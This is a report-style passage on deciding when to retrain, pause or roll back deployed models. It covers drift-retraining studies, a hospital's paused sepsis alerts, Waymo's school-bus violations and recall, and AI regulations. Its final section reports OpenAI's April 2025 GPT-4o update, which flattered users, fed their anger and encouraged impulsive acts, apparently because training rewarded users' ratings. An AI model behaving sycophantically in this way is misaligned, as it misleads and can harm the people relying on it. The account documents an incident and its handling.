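A policy can also limit retraining on purpose. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that keeps a running total of resource use. Each update adds the resources it uses to the total, and every step subtracts a fixed allowance. The higher the total, the more an update must be expected to improve the model. Suppose an update uses 1 unit and the allowance is 0.1 units a step. When the total is zero, the expected gain has to exceed 0.4 on the rule's weighted scale. Straight after an update, the total is 0.9 and the threshold is 1.3, which takes nine steps without an update to fall back to 0.4. A burst of noise can therefore trigger one update but is unlikely to trigger five in a row.

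Piaseczny and colleagues report that their rule achieved higher accuracy than four other policies on four public datasets, within the same budget. The rule needs a new estimate of the model's loss at every step, which an operator whose labels arrive late doesn't have.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, try to predict whether a retraining will pay. Their method fits a simple regression to past results and forecasts how accurate the current model and possible new ones will be in each coming period. For each choice, it then estimates a total cost that the true cost has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and it picks the choice with the lower figure. The cost has two parts:

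Total cost = *α* × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

Here *α* is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. For the insurer in the previous section, retraining cost $45,000 and getting all 10,000 claims in a month wrong would cost $500,000, so *α* is 0.09. A retraining that lowers the error rate from 8% to 2% saves 0.06 of that $500,000, or $30,000, a month and pays for itself in a month and a half.

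Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If *L* is the most that training on data one period newer can change the error rate, and *T* is the number of periods ahead, the best schedule has at most *T* − √(*α*/*L*) retrainings. Suppose a month of newer data changes the insurer's error rate by at most half a percentage point. Then √(0.09/0.005) is about 4.2, and with five months to go the limit is 0.8, so the insurer shouldn't retrain at all and needs no further evidence to decide. If the error rate could change by 6 points, the limit is 3.8, which allows up to three retrainings and doesn't show whether any would be worthwhile. The formula is therefore useful mainly where an operator can rule out sudden change.

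Regol and colleagues compared their forecasts with three drift detectors and with CARA, an earlier cost-aware method. Over a range of retraining costs, forecasting had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. Forecasting's advantage over the next best method was under 0.1% on fake reviews and about 18% on photographs of wild animals, though the result for photographs comes from only three trials.

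On electricity data, the results depended heavily on the retraining cost, *α*. With *α* at 0.9, a planner who knew the future would never have retrained, for a total cost of 2.68. The forecasting method almost never retrained and had a total cost of 2.69, while a policy based on ADWIN retrained once on average, for a total of 3.27. With *α* at 0.1, the ideal schedule had 5.6 retrainings and a total cost of 1.93. The forecasting method retrained only 2.5 times and had a total cost of 2.24, still lower than the 2.39 of the best ADWIN setting. The forecasting method therefore waited too long to retrain when *α* was low, though ADWIN waited even longer. The method also needed labelled data and trained models from about seven earlier periods to start, which a newly deployed system lacks.

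### Continuous small updates

Dasari repeated the comparisons with a model that adjusted itself slightly after every case, and the choice of policy then made no practical difference. On the artificial streams, accuracy after the drift was between 77.1% and 77.4% under all three policies and without any retraining. In 54 paired comparisons across all the data, no policy beat another, or never retraining, by the margin Dasari had set as practical, which was more than 2 percentage points with at least a medium statistical effect size. Even a delay of 2,050 cases made no visible difference.

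"Never retraining" is a misleading name for this policy. The model changed after every case, and each change needed a label, so the operator was constantly gathering complete evidence and adjusting operation. If labels cost the insurer $2 each, this policy would cost $20,000 a month, the same as having people review every claim. The finding is more useful where correct answers arrive quickly and for free, as with a model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand. Dasari didn't test late labels, which would mean that the small updates always fit the model to older cases.

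Constant updating also leaves the operator no fixed version to test. If a payment feed breaks, the model starts learning from the bad records at the next labelled payment, whereas a frozen model would work again as soon as the bank repaired the feed.

### Changed inputs without worse results

Before the main experiment, Dasari checked whether five public datasets contained a change that made a model worse. Three failed this check, including a set of 590,000 card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. In that set, 190 of 428 input features differed between the first and second halves at a significance level of 0.001, but the model's performance either didn't fall or fell in only some test periods.

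With so many payments, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If the test compared the two halves in full, a gap of about half a percentage point between their cumulative distributions would be enough. Even a large change in the inputs can be harmless, as it was for Washington, DC, in Cao's census experiment.

The screening doesn't prove that the fraud model kept performing well. If Dasari measured performance by accuracy, as in the main experiment, a serious failure could be hard to see, because a model that approves every payment is right 96.5% of the time on these data while catching no fraud.

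ADWIN, a detector that monitored errors instead of inputs, also raised false alarms on the same data. In 51 of 54 calibration runs, these alarms used up the whole retraining budget before the drift was supposed to begin. Both results suggest that an operator should respond to a drift alarm by labelling some recent cases, and retrain only if those labels show a loss worth correcting.

### Gates, a canary and holds

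Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, turned this advice into a full procedure called RAR. It allows four responses: continue, retrain, alert a person, or roll back to the earlier model. A retraining has to pass three gates:

1. A drift detector has raised an alarm.
2. At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen at least 5 percentage points below its level before the drift.

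If the detector raises an alarm but another gate stays closed, the procedure alerts a person, keeps the current model in use and monitors it more closely while waiting for stronger evidence.

A new model then goes through a canary release, in which it handles a small share of real cases before it can replace the old one. It first receives every fifth case until 300 of them have labels. In a second stage, it receives every case until another 600 have labels, while the old model scores the same cases in the background. The procedure rolls back if the new model is more than 3 points less accurate than the old one, if it does worse than always giving the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupted.

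To stay in use, the new model must also beat the other model by a large enough margin on the cases where exactly one of them is right. If there are 100 such cases, it must be right on at least 55. This test is lenient by scientific standards, but it still rejects many good models. For example, if a new model is truly 2 percentage points more accurate and exactly one model is right on 20% of cases, it would pass only a little more than half the time with a sample of 600.

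After a rollback, a hold blocks further retraining. If the new model was inaccurate, the hold lasts 1,500 cases unless the old model's accuracy collapses. If the inputs were corrupted, the hold lasts until 200 clean cases arrive in a row, up to a maximum of 5,000 cases, even if the old model's accuracy collapses. The longer hold keeps the operator from training a model on bad data, and the early exit lets retraining resume once the inputs are repaired.

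### What the procedure gained and lost

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 data streams, including electricity prices, flight delays and readings from insect sensors. Eight were real, and the researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to real data. Labels arrived 800 cases late. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for acting. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for a retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20%.

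They predicted that RAR would do better than simpler policies in most conditions. It didn't. When a retraining cost no more than a single wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was either to retrain every 2,700 cases or to retrain at each detector alarm and deploy the new model at once. RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat both of those policies and also beat doing nothing, within these ranges:

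| Stream | Cost of a retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corrupted inputs and then sudden drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices, with added sudden drift | 237 to 961 |

When retraining costs less than each range, the simpler policies' extra retraining adds little cost and improves accuracy. When it costs more, doing nothing is cheaper. The insurer's retraining costs the same as 900 wrong decisions, which falls within all four ranges. But the four streams come from only two original datasets, and on the other nine either no such range existed or repeated runs gave inconsistent results.

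The experiments also compared RAR with a stronger competitor, a cost-aware policy that retrained after an alarm only if the estimated loss of accuracy, multiplied by the expected number of cases until the next alarm, was at least the cost of retraining. This rule is close to the inequality Katz proposes. For the insurer, a 6-point loss over 15,000 claims would just justify retraining. At a retraining cost of 1,000 errors, the nearest value tested, RAR did better than this policy on five streams and worse on seven. An operator in the insurer's position therefore has no strong reason to prefer RAR, the more elaborate procedure.

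At the lowest retraining penalty that Sadeghian and colleagues used for this test, one error per retraining, RAR scored higher without its canary on 11 of 13 streams. Removing the canary also removed rollback, which happens only during a canary. On the forest data, RAR retrained about 61 times with the canary and 99 times without it, and scored about 14,200 points lower with it. That is a loss of about 370 correct predictions for each retraining avoided, so the canary would have started to improve the score on this stream at a penalty of roughly 370 errors per retraining, or slightly more once rollbacks are penalized too. The result is evidence against slowing down nearly free updates, but it is little guide for an operator whose retraining takes weeks of staff time.

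RAR did worse than retraining at every alarm in a test with corrupted flight data, scoring about 301,500 compared with 327,300, even though corrupted inputs should have been the best case for rollback. The researchers made the corruption subtle enough to escape the input checks, and RAR rolled back after it began in 22 of 30 runs. One reason for the lower score was the second gate. RAR started training once 70% of the labels were in, so its models learned from fewer examples. Training on fewer examples can make sense after a real drift, when only recent cases are relevant, but the corruption hadn't changed the relation the model needed to learn.

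The test of the holds was also inconclusive at first, because neither RAR's two kinds of hold nor a single fixed hold was blocking retraining when the real drift arrived. The researchers then built another stream with different timing, in which the single hold blocked retraining through the drift in all 30 runs. RAR's hold ended in time, and RAR was 4.5 points more accurate. This shows that the design can help, but if the drift had come 200 cases earlier, retraining would have been blocked in both versions.

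RAR did avoid unnecessary retraining. On the electricity stream with added sudden drift, it retrained twice before the drift, while the detector-triggered policy retrained 17 times. Retraining less often was better overall if one retraining was counted as worse than about 64 errors.

The procedure also needs time between changes. From the start of a drift, it takes at least 6,390 cases to collect labels, retrain and complete both canary stages. On one insect stream, where sudden changes were at least 25,000 cases apart, RAR beat detector-triggered retraining even at the lowest prices. It did poorly where change was continuous or came back quickly. The procedure also has to wait for delayed labels three times, once before training and once in each canary stage. If the insurer's labels arrive a month late, these waits alone take three months, and many drifts will be followed by another change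 sooner than that.

Getting labels sooner didn't always help. On two insect streams, removing the label delay lowered RAR's score by about 21,000 points on average. Andriotis and colleagues had warned that extra information can make a fixed rule perform worse, and RAR's thresholds stayed the same when the labels came sooner. Of 21 changes to RAR's settings, 10 helped on one group of streams and hurt on another, so an operator can't safely copy the published values.

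### Paying for labels before acting

In RAR, the operator waits for labels to arrive. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) tests Drift2Act, a controller that requests them instead. It obtains labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate that remains valid however often the controller checks it. If the bound is at most 20%, the controller chooses a response that needs few resources, such as recalibration or more labels. If the bound is higher, it immediately passes cases to people and schedules a rollback or retraining.

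A label costs 0.05 units in their accounts, a step of handing cases to people 0.3, a rollback 1.5 and a retraining 12. One test used tissue images from a series of hospitals:

| Policy | Total cost | Steps with an error rate above 20% | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Adapt continuously without labels | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
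| Controller without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

Raising alarms without acting cost little but was nearly useless, even though the alarms came only about two steps later than the full controller's. Adding the bound raised the controller's cost by about a third and removed the remaining unsafe steps, and results on two other streams were similar. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better evidence, because the version without the bound also lacked the rule that passes cases to people. The main results also omit the share of cases that people handled, which matters because a controller that passed on nearly every case would have few unsafe steps of its own.

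The published costs are also hard to reconcile with the published formula for the bound. Even if every labelled answer is correct, the formula requires about 180 labels at the first step to certify an error rate below 20%, and about 370 at the thousandth step. If 10% of the answers are wrong, it requires about 1,400 labels at the hundredth step. These would cost about 70 units, almost three times the controller's total for the whole stream. Lamaakal and colleagues may have used a tighter bound in the experiments than the one they describe. Until someone repeats the test, an operator shouldn't rely on these costs when setting a labelling budget.

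### When waiting for stronger evidence pays

The studies agree most when retraining is either very cheap or very expensive. When it is nearly free, waiting for proof of drift usually loses accuracy and saves little, as the low-cost results of Sadeghian and colleagues show. When retraining costs more than it could recover, the operator shouldn't retrain, however strong the evidence of drift is. Evidence is most useful between these extremes, where the studies differ on how to use it.

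ADWIN-triggered retraining was among the worst policies in Dasari's experiments, but among the best in those of Sadeghian and colleagues when the price of retraining was low. Dasari capped the number of retrainings, gave no credit for unused ones and blocked new ones during long delays. Sadeghian and colleagues set no cap, and their detector triggered retraining often on several streams. The results for recurring drift also conflicted. Dasari's fixed schedule had too few retrainings to keep up with the switches, while Sadeghian and colleagues got their best result on a long insect stream by retraining every 2,700 cases. An operator should therefore work out how many retrainings it will be able to do before choosing a trigger.

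How long to wait also depends on who handles the cases in the meantime. In most of these experiments, the old model keeps making all the decisions during the wait, so each case risks another error. Drift2Act can pass cases to people while it waits. The insurer can likewise send claims to reviewers, so it can wait longer before retraining than these comparisons suggest.

The experiments have other limits. Most of the models were small, such as linear classifiers and decision trees, and none of the studies tested an agent that carries out tasks over many steps. Retraining a large model takes longer and may change behaviour that accuracy scores don't measure. Even among small models, the choice of model affected the results. When Sadeghian and colleagues replaced their decision tree with another simple classifier, RAR went from beating detector-triggered retraining to losing to it in one comparison.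 Their paper and Dasari's are preprints, and the only evidence that the hypotheses were written in advance is the researchers' own records, though both papers include results that contradicted those hypotheses.

The two largest comparisons also count every error as one point, so a missed fraud counts the same as a blocked honest payment. This puts the canary at a disadvantage, because operators use a canary partly to catch a rare release that would do exceptional harm. On the forest data, the canary lost about 14,200 points over 581,000 cases. Preventing one failure as harmful as 14,200 ordinary errors would have made up for that loss, but no stream contained such a failure.

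## Field records and rules from hospitals and roads

Records from hospitals and roads show what people knew when they had to decide. Unlike the replays in the previous section, they can't show what a different response would have done for the same patients or on the same streets. Two cases have unusually good records: a sepsis alarm that a hospital switched off in the first weeks of COVID-19, and a fleet of driverless taxis that kept passing stopped school buses.

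### A sepsis alarm in spring 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if staff treat it early. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from Epic, an electronic health records company, to score patients' risk of sepsis and alert staff when a score is high. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital paused these alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, a 2021 study, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic even though the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and so had fewer patients.

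The hospital paused the alerts without being sure why there were so many. The 2021 study gives two possible reasons. COVID-19 may have changed the mix of patients and made the model less accurate, since a patient with the new virus could have a high fever without the bacterial infection that usually came with one. Or many alerts may have been right but the staff couldn't keep up, since more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Pausing the alerts removed noise if they were mostly false, but it removed real warnings if they were mostly right, in which case a higher alert threshold might have kept the most urgent ones.

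The study counted alerts but didn't check how many were correct, so it can't show which reason mattered more. But the jump across four health systems makes a fault in Michigan's own installation unlikely.

Michigan researchers published better evidence about the model in 2021, from a check on nearly 30,000 patients from 2018 and 2019. The model had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, often raised false alarms, and rarely found a case that staff hadn't already noticed. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, which summarises this check, links the poor results to the pandemic, but the model was already weak before then, because the data end before the pandemic began.

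That suggests the pause did little harm, because staff would have lost only warnings they didn't need. However, staff were busier in April 2020 than in 2018 and may have missed cases they would once have caught. Neither study measured whether the pause harmed anyone. To find out, the hospital would have had to keep the model running without showing staff its alerts, and check later whether those alerts included patients whom staff had treated late.

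The hospital already had the records from 2018 and 2019 when the pandemic started. If someone had checked the model against them in January 2020, the hospital would have known before the crisis how little it would lose by switching off the alerts. An audit can therefore be worth doing even when the operator has no plan to change anything yet.

### Checking the model at each hospital

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. To measure how well the model ranks patients, the study estimated the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The new version did well, with results between 0.82 and 0.92, but only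 a small share of its alerts were correct, the alerts were a heavy burden on staff, and results differed a lot between institutions.

A model can rank patients well even though most of its alerts are false, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 15% of other patients. In a hospital where 5% of patients develop sepsis, about 22% of its alerts are right. In a hospital where only 2% do, about 10% are right, with the same model and error rates. A hospital that relies on another hospital's results may therefore expect alerts to be right about twice as often as they will be. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and silence some of the alerts. The hospital needs the validation to know which alerts it can safely silence.

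The performance of sepsis models can also decline slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a 2022 study, tested a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in its original period. The study also trained models on data up to 2016, with and without a method that adapts to 1,500 unlabelled recent records. Both versions missed a similar number of cases, so adding the unlabelled records seems to have done little to reduce missed cases.

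An annual audit would probably be frequent enough to catch decline at that speed. It would have been too slow in April 2020, when conditions changed within weeks and nurses gave the first warning.

According to the 2026 validation, health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% said they had tested accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested for bias. These figures are self-reported, and hospitals that didn't reply may well check less.

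Someone must also be able to act on the results of a check. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues advise hospitals to set up a governance committee with expertise from several fields and to agree with the developer on ongoing monitoring. Michigan had a committee for clinical AI, which switched the alerts off. Having this committee may be why the hospital could respond to its nurses within weeks.

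### Driverless taxis and school buses

Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the US, must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, repeatedly broke this rule in Austin during the 2025–26 school year. The main dates come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and from documents of the school district and two federal agencies: the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations.

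| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | The school year begins in Austin |
| Mid-September | New Waymo software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows for a bus and then drives on, the first event Waymo later traces to that software |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
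| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 20 November | The school district reports 19 violations and demands that Waymo stop service at school hours |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall of the old software |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus after a remote worker gives a wrong answer |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

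The fault came from an interaction between two functions. Waymo programs its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and in some cases the software then classified its own car as an obstruction while it was waiting for a school bus, and moved it on. Waymo's engineers found this in October while investigating a rise in such events. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Because Waymo owns them all, it had already updated them before it filed the report.

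NHTSA started from a single incident. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. The school district had more direct evidence, from cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes a car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district gave Waymo until the end of 20 November to agree to stop service from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, until further updates were complete and Waymo could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

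Four days later, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA, the regulator, asked in an email whether Waymo had stopped service in those hours or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo chose the recall and kept its cars running. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

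### Whether the fix worked

Five of the 19 violations the district recorded came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. All five may have involved cars with the old software, because the fix didn't reach the last cars until 17 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November at the latest. So the district was wrong to take the five as proof that the updates weren't working. Each car's software version would have shown whether it had the fix, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that information in December.

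The district also complained that the fix was too slow, and this complaint was better founded. Waymo released the update in stages, much like a canary release, which left a known fault on the road for up to twelve days longer. Waymo could have kept cars away from school traffic until they received the update. This would have been the least disruptive restriction available, because it would have applied to fewer cars each day and ended once all of them were updated.

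There was also reason to doubt that one fix would be enough, because some of the violations probably had a different cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven weren't among those 12. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, months before the faulty release.

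NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped correctly for the bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A better driving model wouldn't have prevented this, just as testing the model alone wouldn't have found the outdated repair procedure in Pan and colleagues' example. Waymo needed to change what its cars could do on the basis of a single remote answer.

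By mid-January the Austin total had reached 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update, but the counts were too small to show whether it had. The district had recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the update and five in the eight weeks or so after it. If holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations, and five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four. Five violations would also be consistent with an update that prevented a third of violations, or a larger share if Waymo had put more cars on Austin's streets in the meantime.

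In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix didn't end the violations, but it may have lowered their rate, because the period afterwards was much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by nearly three quarters. The real counts aren't public, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, says NHTSA marked them as confidential.

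Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. If that is complete, it is much stronger evidence than the January count. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between March and November, and even at a rate of one violation a week, going that long without one would be practically impossible by chance. Something must have changed, but it could have been later software, new instructions for remote workers or different routes. The claim also covers only citations. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known event, on 22 September, and nobody issued a citation for it. Austin's count is high partly because its buses carry cameras, and a city without them could have the same problem and report no violations.

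### What stopping at school hours would have cost and taught

The district's two daily periods total about 41 hours in a school week, or a quarter of all hours. They include both rush hours, so Waymo would probably have lost more than a quarter of its Austin rides. Waymo hasn't published its revenue from those hours. Fines were a weak incentive by comparison. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that a ticket costs $300, so 1.5 violations a week would cost Waymo about $450.

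The main concern was the chance of hitting a child, and the record provides very little evidence about it. Waymo stressed that no collision had occurred in any of these events. But even if the chance of a collision were as high as 12% each time a car passed a bus, 24 passes would end without one about 5% of the time. The actual chance is surely far lower, but we can conclude that mainly because we know the cars' sensors for detecting people kept working. The 24 passes without a collision add very little support.

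Waymo's best argument against stopping its taxis was that they do better than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company's chief safety officer says that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, and that people used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. If the taxis had stopped, many passengers would have taken cars with human drivers, and some of those drivers would have passed buses too. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

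To use this argument, Waymo would need to show what percentage of the stopped school buses they encounter each kind of driver passes. Nobody has published those figures for Austin. If Waymo's cars met 300 stopped buses a week there, 1.5 violations a week would be a rate of 0.5%. If they met 1,500, it would be 0.1%. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, whether any car had been kept off the road after an incident, and what procedures the company had for grounding the fleet or restricting its service.

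Even if driverless cars are better than human drivers, a restriction can still be worthwhile if it has few drawbacks and prevents more harm than the replacement trips cause. Waymo made a similar comparison with human drivers after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January, in an incident that apparently didn't involve a bus. The company said that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The figure for the human driver has to be modelled because the same incident can't be repeated with a person driving.

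Stopping service while school buses were running would have prevented violations whether or not the fix worked, so it would have taught Waymo nothing about the fix. In December, Waymo tested its software with school buses at the Austin district, according to a photograph caption in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Such tests can repeat a dangerous situation safely, but they would have revealed the remote worker's mistake only if remote staff took part under normal working conditions.

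A trained driver in each car at school hours would have provided both protection and evidence. The driver would brake if the car started to pass a bus, and Waymo would record each intervention as an avoided violation. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without an intervention would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Two such weeks would therefore have been enough to show that the rate had fallen, provided the same number of cars drove the same routes. Showing that it had fallen by at least 80% would have taken about ten such weeks. Waymo would have had to pay the drivers, but it could have kept its passengers and given the district an answer before the winter holidays.

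### When Waymo restricted service first

Waymo did restrict its service in two later cases. One fault could make a car on a fast road slow down for a flooded lane and then drive into the water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this fault in part. The company had no finished fix. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and changed its maps, and that all affected cars had these interim changes by 20 April 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the other fault, which could make a car enter a freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

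Waymo had a fix ready for the school bus problem in November 2025, but had none in the two later cases. Waiting is easier to defend when a repair is days away, but Waymo still had to find out whether the fix worked, and it had been on every car for only three days when the company refused the district's request. In the two later cases, the restriction also matched the danger closely. Floods on fast roads didn't require Waymo to stop its taxis on dry city streets. A restriction during school hours would have been much wider, since most trips in those hours never meet a stopped bus. Avoiding streets on active bus routes might have achieved nearly as much with less disruption, if the district had shared its timetable.

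### Rules that decide the response in advance

In both main cases, people argued about the right response after the trouble had started. Some rules move part of that argument earlier. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device itself. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing each one, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

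For a sepsis model, such a plan might permit retraining once a year on newer patient records. The protocol would name the test data, set a minimum share of cases the new version must catch and a maximum number of false alarms, and prohibit the use of any version that fails a test. This resembles a pre-posterior analysis, and it also removes the temptation to relax these requirements after a disappointing result.

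A change control plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. In April 2020, retraining would have required labelled records of COVID-19 patients, which hardly any hospital had, and a yearly retraining schedule would have been too slow. The plan also covers only what the maker may alter, so a hospital with unreliable alerts still has to decide for itself whether to switch them off.

Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the organisation has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that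 doesn't comply with the law. After a postponement in 2026, these duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act's test for suspension is "reason to consider", which requires much less than proof, so an operator can't wait for a statistical test to reach the customary 5% level. The risk does have to go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal use, and the Act gives no number for that. Driverless taxis fall mostly under separate EU vehicle rules, but the Austin dispute shows how each side might argue under similar wording. The district would point to the student in the road, and Waymo would reply that its cars pass fewer buses than human drivers do. A duty to suspend the whole system could also be excessive where restricting it for a few hours a day would be enough.

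NIST's voluntary risk framework also calls for organisations to stop development and deployment safely when severe harm is occurring or serious harm is imminent, until the risk can be managed. Each organisation decides which measurements would indicate severe or imminent harm. For the sepsis alerts, Michigan's committee could decide this and act the same day. In Austin, the people with the best early evidence worked for the school district, which could only write letters to the company that ran the cars.

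## Case reports from developers of language models and agents

A company that runs its own language model can both see the evidence about it and switch it off, which the school district in Austin couldn't do. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published several accounts of pausing, withdrawing or restoring a system. In most of these cases, the company paused or withdrew the system before it knew exactly what had gone wrong.

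### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released the update. The automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test that tracked the ratings and habits of a small number of users who tried the new version. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

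The A/B test was weak evidence about sycophancy because people often like a model that agrees with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten is sycophantic. User ratings are good for 90% of sound updates and 80% of sycophantic ones, while testers feel uneasy about 10% of sound updates and 50% of sycophantic ones. Good ratings then lower the probability of sycophancy only from 10% to 9%. If the testers are also uneasy, and the two signals are independent, the probability rises to 33%. Holding the update back would then be worthwhile if releasing a sycophantic model did more than three times as much harm as a delay. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so the harm from releasing a sycophantic model would probably exceed that threshold.

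A direct test for sycophancy would have been better than either signal, and OpenAI had reason to build one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for model behaviour had a section on avoiding sycophancy.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI was sure something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. It worked out a likely cause only afterwards. Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had apparently combined to make the model sycophantic.

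OpenAI could act without this diagnosis because it had kept the earlier version and knew how that version behaved. Waiting for an explanation would have exposed more users to the update and wouldn't have changed the decision. The update had already passed an A/B test, which worked much like a canary release, so a longer test with the same measurements would probably have produced the same result.

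The company never restored the withdrawn update. For later updates, it promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over doubts it couldn't quantify, even if the A/B results were good. But experienced testers will have some doubt about almost any new model, so someone must still decide which doubts are serious enough to block a release.

### A long-running agent, paused and restored

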